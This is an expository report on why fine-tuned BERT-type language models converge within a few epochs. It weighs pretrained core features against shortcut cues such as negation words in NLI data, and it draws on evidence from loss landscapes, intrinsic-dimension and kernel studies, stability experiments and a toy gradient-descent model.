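# Shortcut learning and fast convergence in fine-tuned language models

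## Fine-tuning, shortcuts and the question of speed

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on labelled examples of one task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. For BERT, a model that Google researchers published in 2018, and its many successors, test accuracy usually comes close to its final level within one to five epochs, or passes over the training examples. Fine-tuning could be this fast because the model had already learned most of what the task requires in its first round of training. It could also be fast because the model has learned a shortcut, which means it relies on an easy cue in the examples, such as a word that happens to go with one of the labels. A model that relies on a shortcut scores well until it is tested on texts where the cue goes with a different label.

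BERT is old by the standards of the field, but models of its type are still widely used. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) presented a modernised version in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* and noted that many working search and classification systems still ran on the original BERT. They also reported that over half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public model repository, were retrieval models of this type.

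### From pretrained encoder to classifier

An encoder is a network that turns each word or piece of a word in a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The smaller BERT model produces 768 numbers per word piece and has 110 million weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, set those weights in a stage called pretraining. They picked 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, blanked out most of them, and trained the network to guess the originals from the words on both sides. The network went over 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia about 40 times, and none of the text had to be labeled. Guessing a missing word well depends partly on grammar and word meaning, so the vectors come to carry information about both.

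Most of the research on shortcuts uses a task called natural language inference (NLI), in which the model reads a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and gives the pair one of three labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, defined the label as entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false whenever the premise is true, and neutral otherwise. Their dataset, MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs. It followed SNLI, for which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed photo captions to paid online workers and asked them to write one new sentence for each label.

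One SNLI premise reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The workers' hypotheses for it were:

- **Entailment:** "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The seller and the two men already make three.
- **Neutral:** "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." She may be, but the premise gives no reason for the sale.
- **Contradiction:** "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." That can't be true if she is selling them.

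To turn BERT into an NLI classifier, a programmer joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker in front, and takes the vector *c* that the encoder produces at the marker's position. A new output layer, a 3 × 768 matrix of weights *W*, turns *c* into three scores, one per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, *p* = softmax(*Wc*). Only these 2,304 weights start out random. The other 110 million start from their pretrained values.

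At the first fine-tuning step on the contradiction pair above, the output layer is still random, so each of the three labels gets a probability of about one third. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right label's probability, here about 1.10. The error for each label is its probability minus its correct value, which is one for contradiction and zero for the others. The error is therefore about −2/3 for contradiction and 1/3 for each of the other two. Plain gradient descent subtracts the learning rate times each label's error times *c* from that label's row of *W*. This moves the contradiction row towards *c* and the other two away from it. The errors also pass backwards through the encoder, and every weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have made "contradiction" more probable for this pair. In practice, each step averages over 16 or 32 pairs, and the Adam optimiser rescales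 the changes so that no weight moves by much more than the learning rate.

This arithmetic does not distinguish good reasons for the label from bad ones. The vector *c* may encode that people who sell things take money for them, and it may also encode that the hypothesis contains the word "not". The step strengthens the label's link to both, and over thousands of steps the links that grow are those to the features that occur most consistently with the label.

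Fine-tuning usually uses a learning rate of about 2e-5 (0.00002) and runs for two to five epochs. Devlin and colleagues recommended rates from 2e-5 to 5e-5, batches of 16 or 32 examples, and two to four epochs. On GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes MNLI, they used three epochs and batches of 32, which comes to roughly 36,800 steps for MNLI. Each of their fine-tuning runs took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors, while pretraining took four days on several of them. The smaller BERT reached 84.6% on MNLI. The larger BERT sometimes failed to train stably on small datasets, so the team restarted it several times and kept the best run. The recipe has changed little since. *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which compares matched encoders and text-generating models, tries rates from 1e-5 to 1e-4 and one to four epochs for MNLI, though up to twelve for some other GLUE tasks.

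In this report, "fast convergence" means that accuracy on new examples of the same kind levels off quickly, before the model has finished fitting its training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) explained in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that practitioners stop after a few epochs because average test accuracy levels off quickly. When they trained BERT on MNLI without stopping early, training accuracy rose from 91.5% to 99.9%, while test accuracy went from 82.8% to 82.5%.

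### When a correlation becomes a shortcut

The hypothesis about the money contains "not". In both SNLI and MNLI, negation words appear far more often in contradictions than in other pairs. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced this pattern to the workers' habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. People who have to write a false sentence about a photo quickly will often just negate something.

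The presence of a negation word is a *cue*, a simple property of the input that a program can detect without solving the task (here, without even reading the premise). The association between this cue and the contradiction label is a *spurious correlation*, because it holds in the training data but is not part of what contradiction means. A *core feature* is a property that determines the right label under the definition of the task. Here, the core feature is the clash between selling sticks and taking no money for them. The label in this example is correct, as are the labels of most pairs like it. Gururangan and colleagues attribute the fault to the distribution of the examples rather than to any single example.

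A model trained on data with this correlation may not *use* it. Two classifiers trained on the same pairs could learn different rules. One might associate negation words with contradiction, while the other compares what the two sentences assert. Both would label the money sentence correctly. But if the hypothesis for the same premise is "The woman is not alone," the correct label is entailment, because she is talking to two men. The first classifier would predict contradiction, and the second would predict entailment. The correlation is a *shortcut* only in the first classifier, which relies on it. A pair like this one, where the cue points to the wrong label, is a *counterexample*, or a minority example when such pairs are rare in the training set.

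A fair test of reliance on "not" removes the word but keeps the label, for instance with "The woman is giving all her sticks away for free." Just deleting "not" would be a poor test, because "A woman is taking money for her sticks" is no longer a contradiction, so a sound classifier should also change its answer.

Models also rely on shortcuts to different degrees. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT to sort short texts into four emotions. They inserted the word "honestly" into none of the neutral texts, all of the excited ones, and intermediate shares of the amused and joyful ones. The model scored 91.4% on test texts with the same pattern and 20.3% when the pattern was reversed. For a second task, predicting palate ratings from beer reviews, they used the same set of rates but a subtler cue, an added passage about the beer's aroma instead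 of one about its appearance. Accuracy fell only from 78.8% to 66.4%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but two equally strong correlations led to very different amounts of reliance.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the name "shortcut learning" to a set of failures that different fields had been describing separately. They defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. In their toy example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training images and moons in the other two corners, so the network learned to classify the shapes by position. It easily classified new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Geirhos and colleagues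 also distinguished the "shortcut opportunity" in a dataset from the decision rule a model ends up with, the same distinction as in the bamboo-stick example.

Older names for shortcut learning are still in use. Machine-learning researchers write about dataset bias, learning under covariate shift, or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do sums but was responding to involuntary signals from its handler. Du, He and colleagues (2022) add "superficial correlations" and "right for wrong reasons" in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, a survey mostly about fine-tuned models with under a billion weights. Educational researchers call the human version surface learning. Psychologists who work with animals call it unintended cue learning, and Geirhos and colleagues repeat a story about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze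 until the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

### What an average can hide

*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on test data drawn in the same way as the training data, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data drawn differently. The difference that matters for studying shortcuts is in how the cues relate to the labels, and a change of subject or style may leave that relation intact. MNLI has a second test set from genres absent from the training set, such as fundraising letters and face-to-face conversation. The smaller BERT scores 83.4% on it, against 84.6% on the test set from the training genres. This small drop is weak evidence about whether BERT relies on cues in the hypotheses that give away the label, because the same kind of workers wrote the hypotheses in both sets to the same kind of instructions. Gururangan and colleagues found that these cues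 were nearly as informative in the new genres as in the old ones.

A more direct approach is to group the test examples by label and cue and compute the accuracy of each group. The lowest of these accuracies is the *worst-group accuracy*. The invented counts below are for a classifier that only has to decide whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise.

| True label | Negation word in hypothesis? | Examples | Correct | Accuracy |
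|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Yes | 200 | 198 | 99% |
| Contradiction | No | 200 | 174 | 87% |
| No contradiction | No | 550 | 528 | 96% |
| No contradiction | Yes | 50 | 20 | **40%** |
| All | | 1,000 | 920 | **92%** |

"The woman is not alone" belongs in the fourth row. That group is so small that getting every one of its examples wrong would lower the average by only two more points. If the four groups were equally common, the same classifier would score 80.5%. Accuracy on any mix of the groups is a weighted mean of the four group accuracies, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy as long as the examples inside each group stay the same. Sagawa and colleagues used this lower bound to justify worst-group accuracy as a target for training.

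Their real figures are milder than the invented ones but show the same pattern. They divided MNLI into six groups, splitting each of the three labels by whether the example contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailment with negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. With standard training, which minimises the average loss without correcting for cues, BERT scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), which uses the same division, identifies neutral pairs with negation words as the usual worst group. Stopping early barely changed the scores, giving 82.8% on average and 66.0% on the worst group. So the gap was already there when average accuracy levelled off, and further training to near-perfect accuracy on the training data did not close it.

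### Two explanations for fast convergence

Both explanations are claims about *extractability*, meaning how easily a simple classifier can read a feature from the model's vectors before any fine-tuning.

According to one explanation, the core features are highly extractable because pretraining has already encoded something close to "these two statements clash" in the vectors, so fine-tuning only has to connect it to a label. Devlin and colleagues reported a consistent result on a different task, finding names in text. They left BERT's weights unchanged and trained a separate network on its vectors, and the best version came within 0.3 points of fine-tuning the whole model on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. However, that separate network was itself fairly powerful, and finding names is very different from inference. They also warned that the vector at the front marker, which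 an NLI classifier uses, is not a meaningful summary of the sentence before fine-tuning.

The other explanation is that the cues themselves are easy to extract. Whether a sentence contains "not" is presumably about the easiest thing to read from an encoder's output, and gradient descent tends to fit simple functions of the input before complex ones (simplicity bias). In the proposed mechanism that *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) summarises, frequent, superficial words reduce the training loss quickly, so the model picks them up in the early iterations, and this hinders later improvement. Du and colleagues give a similar account, but both papers are surveys of other people's experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

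Both can be true. Within the first epoch, a model might learn to classify the money sentence mostly from "not" and the loading-dock sentence from its content. The MNLI figures look like such a mixture. A classifier that predicted contradiction at every negation word would get all the neutral pairs with negation wrong, while BERT gets about two thirds of its worst group right, though this is much lower than its average accuracy. Part of that gap may arise because such pairs are rare or inherently harder, and group accuracies alone can't separate these causes from reliance on the cue.

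Taken in their pure forms, the explanations predict different things:

| Observation | If core features are accessible | If only cues are accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curves | Accuracy rises early and together, with or without the cue's help | Accuracy rises early where the cue is right; on counterexamples it stays low, or rises much later |
| Counterexamples after training | Accuracy close to the average | Accuracy far below the average, even below chance |
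| Cue removed from the training data | Training about as fast, final accuracy about the same | Slower training or a lower final accuracy |
| Cue removed from a test example, label unchanged | Same prediction | Prediction often changes |

The table omits the learning curve of average accuracy against training steps because it looks the same in both columns. A quick rise shows only that the model found something predictive and easy to extract. Researchers therefore have to plot accuracy on counterexamples separately or build test sets from them, such as HANS, which targets cues based on word overlap between premise and hypothesis.

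Researchers also dispute where the burden of proof lies. Geirhos and colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology and propose never crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning explains the result adequately. This is a healthy habit, but it depends heavily on what counts as "adequately". In the invented table, a negation rule explains the 99% in the first row. It doesn't explain the 87% on contradictions without any negation word, so a shortcut explanation of that result would need another cue that nobody has listed.

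Unlisted cues also make the removal test hard to interpret. If training stays fast after an experimenter removes the negation cue, the reason may be accessible core features or another cue. Removal can even create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it predicts the label again, in the opposite direction. They suggested balancing such words across the labels instead.

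## Measurements of how fast pretrained encoders fit a task

A direct way to measure what pretraining adds is to train the same network twice on the same task, once from BERT's weights and once from random ones. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2019) did this with the larger BERT on four tasks in *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT*. Two were the inference tasks MNLI and RTE, the latter with only about 2,500 training pairs. The others were SST-2, classifying sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and MRPC, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases.

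Fine-tuning from BERT's weights ran for three to five epochs. A randomly initialized network needed 8 epochs on SST-2 and 16 on the other three tasks. On MNLI, with batches of 64, 16 epochs is about 98,000 steps, compared with at most 31,000 for BERT. Even so, the random network's training loss tended to end higher, and on RTE it barely fell in the first few epochs.

Their curves plot training loss, which can keep falling long after accuracy on new examples has levelled off. The table below adds accuracy scores without pretraining from *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* (2021), which also trained a BERT-type network from scratch. The two accuracy columns come from different experiments, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

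| Task | Epochs from BERT's weights | Epochs from random weights | Accuracy, BERT-large | Accuracy from scratch (other study) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3–5 | 16 | 86.5% | 61.4% |
| SST-2 | 3–5 | 8 | 94.0% | 81.0% |
| RTE | 3–5 | 16 | 75.5% | 54.2% |

The MNLI gap has held up elsewhere. *Hierarchical Multitask Learning Approach for BERT* (2020) reports 84.4% with pretraining and 61.2% without.

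This gap counts against the simplest cue explanation, that BERT uses only single-word cues. A randomly initialized network can also learn that "not" goes with contradiction, since MNLI contains plenty of examples. If BERT used only such cues, pretraining might save some epochs, but it shouldn't add more than 20 points of accuracy. The gap doesn't rule out subtler cues, such as "predict contradiction if the two sentences contain words with opposite meanings", which a model with pretrained word meanings would find much sooner.

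The random networks may also be weak baselines. Hao and colleagues kept most settings the same for them as for pretrained BERT, and a learning rate of 3e-5 that suits BERT may be too low for a network trained from scratch. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), a randomly initialised network scored lower on two tasks after training than pretrained BERT did before any fine-tuning. BERT should be close to guessing at that point, so the random network had probably learned almost nothing.

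Some of the speed may have little to do with language. *Is BERT a Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Learner?* also covers non-text datasets, with their symbols mapped to BERT's word pieces. BERT's training loss still fell faster on these datasets than that of a network trained from scratch. Knowing what words mean can't help on such data, so pretraining must also make the weights easier to train.

The benefit of pretraining does not always require a huge outside corpus. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) describes networks pretrained only on the task's own unlabelled text, which did better than off-the-shelf models on 7 of 10 datasets. *Hierarchical Multitask Learning Approach for BERT* reports a smaller benefit on MNLI, where pretraining on a small amount of data raised accuracy from 61.2% to 70.2%, well under half of standard BERT's gain.

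### Newer encoders

ModernBERT, Warner and colleagues' 2024 update of BERT, seems to fit tasks at least as fast as the original, though the evidence is thin. In *ModernBERT is More Efficient than Conventional BERT for Chest CT Findings Classification*, Yamagishi, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Japanese versions of both models to detect 18 conditions in radiology reports. They trained both on 18,222 reports for four epochs with identical settings. ModernBERT's loss fell and its F1 score rose faster during the first epoch, but BERT finished with a slightly lower validation loss. On 150 test reports, ModernBERT got all 18 labels right in 112 cases and BERT in 109, a difference that could easily be chance. The models also had different vocabularies and very different pretraining data, which may explain the early lead instead of ModernBERT's design.

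Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025), in *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, removed the difference in data by pretraining a French ModernBERT on the same text as two existing French models. One was built like RoBERTa (a BERT-type model with a longer pretraining run) and the other like DeBERTaV3, a stronger design from 2021. After fine-tuning on the French part of XNLI, a translated inference benchmark, ModernBERT scored 83.3%, the RoBERTa design 81.8% and the DeBERTaV3 design 84.8%. The study's curves plot scores over the course of pretraining, so they don't show which model fine-tunes fastest. But several ModernBERT runs failed to converge on a question-answering task where the older designs had no such failures, and ModernBERT was unusually sensitive to the learning rate. Neither study trained a ModernBERT from scratch on the task, so neither measured how much of its speed comes from pretraining.

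### The shape of the loss

Hao and colleagues also investigated why training from BERT's weights goes so smoothly. The loss depends on all 345 million weights of the larger BERT and can't be plotted in full, so they plotted slices of it.

Call the weights before training θ₀ and the weights after training θ₁. The difference δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ is the direction in which training moved the model overall. Hao and colleagues computed the training loss *J* along that line:

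*f*(α) = *J*(θ₀ + αδ₁)

The loss *J*(θ₀ + αδ₁) is that of the starting model at α = 0, that of the fine-tuned model at α = 1, and that of a blend of the two in between. To plot a surface, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a different dataset, took the direction in which the weights moved as δ₂, and rescaled it to the same length as δ₁. The height of the surface at (α, β) is *J*(θ₀ + αδ₁ + βδ₂). They sampled 40 values from −4 to 4 on each axis and kept the output layer fixed at its learned values so that the surface would reflect only changes in the encoder. To trace a training run on the surface, they calculated after each epoch how far the weights had moved along δ₁ and how far they had deviated from it.

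On BERT's loss maps, the fine-tuned model lies in a broad basin, and the loss falls almost steadily on the way there from the pretrained weights. Even the direction of the first epoch leads into the basin. The randomly initialized network ends in a much narrower dip. In its first few epochs it moves away from where it finally settles, and on MRPC its path crosses a ridge of higher loss. BERT also tends to stay in the basin once it gets there. After five epochs on MRPC, another twenty left its accuracy about the same.

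These are two-dimensional slices of an enormous space, and other slices could look rougher. Hao and colleagues link wide basins to better generalisation, as many do, but they measured generalisation on development data drawn in the same way as the training data. A model that relies on "not" would also do well on such data, and its basin could be wide too.

Hao and colleagues also tested which layers matter by resetting some of them to their pretrained values after fine-tuning. On MNLI, resetting the bottom 8 of 24 layers changed accuracy from 86.5% to 86.7%, while resetting the top 8 cut it to 32.9%, about chance for three labels. So the lower layers hardly need to change, which fits the idea that they already compute useful features. The drop from resetting the top layers is harder to interpret, because the output layer had adapted to the fine-tuned versions and might have worked with the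 pretrained ones if retrained.

### Intrinsic dimension

If good solutions really surround the pretrained weights on many sides, even a crude search should find one. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turned this into a measurement by restricting fine-tuning to a few random directions. They wrote the weights as

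θ = θ₀ + *Pz*

where θ₀ holds the *D* pretrained weights, *z* is a short list of *d* numbers, and *P* is a random *D* × *d* matrix that never changes. The procedure goes like this:

1. Fine-tune all the weights in the usual way and note the score. If it is 85%, the target is 90% of that, or 76.5%.
2. Choose a length *d*, draw *P* at random and set *z* to zero, so that training starts exactly at the pretrained model.
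3. Train only *z*. Changing one of its numbers shifts all the weights at once, in proportions that *P* fixes.
4. Repeat with other lengths. The smallest *d* that reaches the target is the estimated *intrinsic dimension*, written *d*₉₀.

In three dimensions, a random line will almost always hit a given infinite plane but almost always miss a given line. In general, a random *d*-dimensional slice of a *D*-dimensional space can be expected to hit a target only if the target extends in at least *D* − *d* dimensions. So if the value is small, and a few hundred random directions are enough, good solutions must be very common near the starting point.

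Storing *P* as an ordinary matrix would take 1.42 terabytes for the larger RoBERTa with *d* = 1,000. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore used the Fastfood transform, a product of simple random and fixed matrices that a computer can apply without constructing *P*. They also tried a variant that uses one of the *d* trained numbers per layer as a scaling factor, so training can concentrate its changes in the layers that need them.

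For the smaller BERT, which has 110 million weights, the plain method estimated 1,861 dimensions on MRPC. The table lists the other estimates, including those for QQP, a dataset of about 363,000 question pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the two questions mean the same thing.

| Model | MRPC, plain | MRPC, layer scaling | QQP, plain | QQP, layer scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,861 | 1,608 | 9,295 | 8,030 |
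| BERT-large | 2,493 | 1,037 | 1,389 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 322 | 207 | 774 | 774 |

Larger models generally need fewer dimensions. Aghajanyan and colleagues found this trend when they applied the layer-scaling method to a wide range of published models, although the estimates for BERT on MRPC without layer scaling show the opposite. The published models differ in pretraining as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

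Their experiment on the length of pretraining is better controlled. They trained a RoBERTa-base from scratch for 200,000 steps and estimated *d*₉₀ on six tasks every 10,000 steps. *d*₉₀ fell steadily throughout, although pretraining included no labelled data from the tasks. Easier tasks, such as sorting Yelp reviews by sentiment, had a lower *d*₉₀ than harder ones at every stage.

Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret *d* as the length of the task's description, given the pretrained model. On this view, pretraining compresses tasks, and about 200 numbers, less than a kilobyte, are enough to specify MRPC for the larger RoBERTa. They support this with an upper bound on the error rate on new examples, equal to the training error plus a term that grows as √(*d*/*m*), where *m* is the number of training examples. The total number of weights does not appear in the bound. With *m* around 3,700, √(*d*/*m*)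 is about 0.24 for RoBERTa-large at 207 dimensions and 0.71 for BERT-base at 1,861, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. The bound covers only models trained inside the random slice, and it assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. A shortcut usually has a very short description, so a model that relies on one could still satisfy the bound.

### Subspaces found by fine-tuning

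Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, looked for better directions than random ones. They fine-tuned a model normally for 32 epochs (64 on MNLI), saved the weights after each epoch, and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which each layer's weights had moved. Then they retrained the model from its pretrained weights, allowing each layer's weights to move only in those 32 or 64 directions.

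The smaller BERT averaged 81.2 points over eight GLUE tasks when training was restricted to the chosen directions, against 82.1 with full fine-tuning. The same number of random directions gave 72.5, and freezing the encoder's layers gave 69.8. However, the chosen directions came from a full fine-tuning run on the same task, so the search space was built from an existing solution. The word embeddings and output layer were also trained without the restriction.

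A further experiment avoids part of this circularity. Zhang and colleagues built a space from one fine-tuned checkpoint for each of the other seven tasks and trained on the eighth within that space. The average score was 76.5, compared with 70.8 for eight random directions. On RTE the score was 75.2%, above the 66.9% from full fine-tuning, probably because MNLI was among the seven and a small inference dataset benefits from directions learned on a large one. The two datasets could share a core feature or a cue such as word overlap between the sentences, and we can't tell which from directions in weight space.

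These scores also show that the 90% target can be lenient. Full fine-tuning of the smaller BERT gave 84.5% on MRPC, so the target is 76.0%. A classifier that always answers "paraphrase" gets about 68%, so a model can reach the target with less than half of the improvement that full fine-tuning makes over that baseline. On SST-2, full fine-tuning scored 92.0%, and the model with frozen encoder layers scored 88.8%, well above the 82.8% target. So *d*₉₀ measures how easily a model gets most of its score and gives little weight to the last few points, which are likely to depend on difficult examples and counterexamples.

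### Fine-tuning as linear training on fixed features

A model that moves only a short way through a smooth region should behave much like its own linear approximation. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this is true of fine-tuning. For an input *x* and a model output *f*, the approximation is

*f*(*x*; θ) ≈ *f*(*x*; θ₀) + ⟨∇*f*(*x*; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩

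The gradient ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each weight. In this picture, the gradient's entries are features of *x* fixed by pretraining, and fine-tuning only adjusts their coefficients.

The *kernel* *K*(*x*, *x*′) = ⟨∇*f*(*x*; θ₀), ∇*f*(*x*′; θ₀)⟩ measures how similar two inputs are in terms of these features. One step of plain gradient descent on a training example *x*′ changes the output for *x* by about −ηχ*K*(*x*, *x*′), where η is the learning rate and χ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for *x*′. Suppose two hypotheses share the word "not" and little else. If their *K* is large in the pretrained model, training on one labelled as a contradiction also pushes the model's output for the other towards contradiction. The theory of why gradient descent favours some features over others builds on calculations like this.

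Malladi and colleagues called training kernel-like only if the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning and the features stayed roughly the same throughout. They tested RoBERTa-base on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem, for instance by adding "It was" and a blank to a film review and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible". This makes the task resemble pretraining and avoids adding a new, randomly initialized output layer.

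Eight of the 14 tasks consistently behaved this way. On SST-2 with 64 examples per label, a classifier that used only the fixed kernel scored 89.2%, against 89.7% for fine-tuning. MNLI and SNLI were among the tasks that did not fit the pattern. The kernel scored 60.4% on MNLI, against 68.7% for fine-tuning, and 65.5% on SNLI, against 77.3%. Malladi and colleagues suspect the wording of the fill-in-the-blank prompts, since putting "Maybe" between a premise and a neutral hypothesis often makes an ungrammatical sentence, but they say the inference tasks remain puzzling.

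Their theory also helps to explain the low intrinsic dimensions. Random projections approximately preserve inner products, so if fine-tuning follows a kernel, restricting it to enough random directions leaves the kernel, and therefore the training, nearly unchanged. But this explanation only works where the kernel description holds. On tasks where the kernel was 3 points behind fine-tuning with a fill-in prompt, it was up to 16 points behind with an ordinary new output layer. So "linear training on fixed features" is at best a rough approximation for a standard NLI classifier.

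### Small datasets and failed runs

Fine-tuning isn't always fast or smooth. Devlin and colleagues had to restart fine-tuning of the larger BERT model several times on small datasets, and Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) investigated why in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*. They fine-tuned the model with 25 random seeds per dataset, varying only details such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer. With the usual three epochs, accuracy on RTE averaged 50.9%, below the 53% from always choosing the more common answer, although the best seed reached 67.5%.

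In the failed runs, almost no gradient reached the lower layers, and the training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving two labels equal probability. One cause was that BERT's version of the Adam optimiser left out the usual bias correction, which shrinks the first steps. With the settings Mosbach and colleagues list, the correction multiplies the tenth step by about 0.15, so without it that step is more than six times as large. They then drew a loss surface like those of Hao and colleagues, with one axis pointing to a failed model and the other to a successful one. The failed model was in a separate, worse valley behind a barrier. Although BERT's weights are a good starting point, a bad first few dozen steps can make fine-tuning fail.

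Small datasets had usually taken the blame for this instability. Mosbach and colleagues cut three larger datasets to 1,000 examples each and saw many more failures after three epochs. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many *steps* as the full dataset would have taken, the failures nearly disappeared. Three epochs of RTE in batches of 16 are only about 470 steps, against tens of thousands for MNLI. Their remedy was to restore the bias correction and train for 20 epochs:

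| Dataset (score) | Three epochs, mean ± standard deviation | Twenty epochs with correction |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 67.3 ± 2.7 |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 90.3 ± 0.8 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation) | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |

CoLA tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatical, with a score of 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect performance. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) also concludes that three epochs are too few on small datasets. The problem hardly arises on MNLI, at least for the smaller BERT, for which *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) reports 83.3% ± 0.1 over three runs. The claim that pretrained encoders converge within a few epochs therefore applies mostly to large datasets, where a few epochs contain many steps.

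After the fix, runs with almost the same training loss still differed in accuracy on the development set, so they can't all have learned the same rule.

### Separating core features from cues

A low intrinsic dimension, like a steep learning curve, shows that *some* predictive feature is easy to reach from the pretrained weights, but not which one. Comparing BERT with a random network doesn't help much to identify it either, because pretraining could make both core features and cues easier to reach.

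Changing the labels could make intrinsic dimension more informative. An experimenter could estimate *d*₉₀ first for the cue alone, by asking the model only whether the hypothesis contains "not", then for MNLI itself, and then for a version of MNLI in which negation words are equally common under all three labels. If the dimension were much higher for the balanced version than for the original, much of the original ease would have come from the cue. If it were about the same, the model might have switched to another cue. Aghajanyan and colleagues didn't run this comparison. Their closest result is for ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers deliberately tried to fool existing models, which weakens many familiar cues. ANLI had a higher dimension than the easier tasks, as the cue explanation predicts, but it is also harder in ways unrelated to cues.

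The results on PAWS-X, the paraphrase task in the study by Antoun and colleagues, are weak evidence against a shortcut explanation. The sentence pairs share most of their words whether or not they are paraphrases, so word overlap is a poor guide to the label. All the encoders reached 92% to 93% after fine-tuning. Overlap can't explain those scores, though other cues might, and the study gives no learning curves for the task.

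An easier control would be to compute the accuracy of the models trained in a random subspace separately for examples where the cue predicts the right label and examples where it predicts the wrong one. Entailment pairs with negation are so rare in MNLI that a model could get every one of them wrong and still comfortably pass the 90% target. Neither Aghajanyan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues split their scores this way. For ordinary fine-tuning, researchers have done the equivalent by plotting separate learning curves for counterexamples, which can show whether a model learns the cue first and the core feature later.

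## Theory: why gradient descent picks up easy features first

A linear classifier with two features shows how a model can learn a cue before a more reliable core feature. Suppose the classifier decides whether a hypothesis contradicts its premise, and the label *y* is +1 for contradiction and −1 otherwise. The cue is always +3 or −3, and its sign agrees with the label on 90% of the training examples. The core feature is always +1 or −1, and its sign agrees with the label on 98%.

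The output is *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ is the cue and *x*₂ the core feature, and the classifier predicts contradiction when *f* is positive. The loss is logistic, log(1 + exp(−*yf*)), the two-label version of the loss used to fine-tune BERT. On each example, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the product of *y*, the feature's value and the error, where the error is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label.

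Both weights start at zero, so the error is ½ on every example. Averaged over the training set, the push on a weight is

½ × size × (2 × agreement − 1)

The expression in brackets is the share of examples on which the feature is right minus the share on which it is wrong. The push is ½ × 3 × 0.8 = 1.2 for the cue and ½ × 1 × 0.96 = 0.48 for the core feature. Size counts a second time because a feature contributes its weight times its size to the output. The cue's contribution therefore grows at a rate of 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 and the core feature's at 1 × 0.48 = 0.48. The cue's contribution grows 7.5 times as fast, although the cue is wrong five times as often.

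What happens next depends on how often both features are wrong on the same example. The table is for the case where their mistakes are independent, the learning rate is 0.1, and each step averages the gradient over all the examples.

| Step | Cue's contribution | Core feature's contribution | Average accuracy | Accuracy on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.29 | 90% | 0% |
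| 30 | 1.81 | 0.61 | 90% | 0% |
| 80 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 90% | 0% |
| 120 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 98% | 98% |
| Limit | 2.20 | 3.89 | 98% | 98% |

When the two features disagree, the one with the larger contribution decides the prediction. By step 30, the error has fallen to about 0.08 on examples where both features are right, but it has risen to 0.77 on examples where only the core feature is right. The second group makes up 9.8% of the data and now accounts for about as much of the gradient as the first, which makes up 88.2%. The two groups push the cue's weight in opposite directions and nearly cancel, so that weight stops growing. Both groups increase the core feature's weight, which overtakes the cue's at about step 116.

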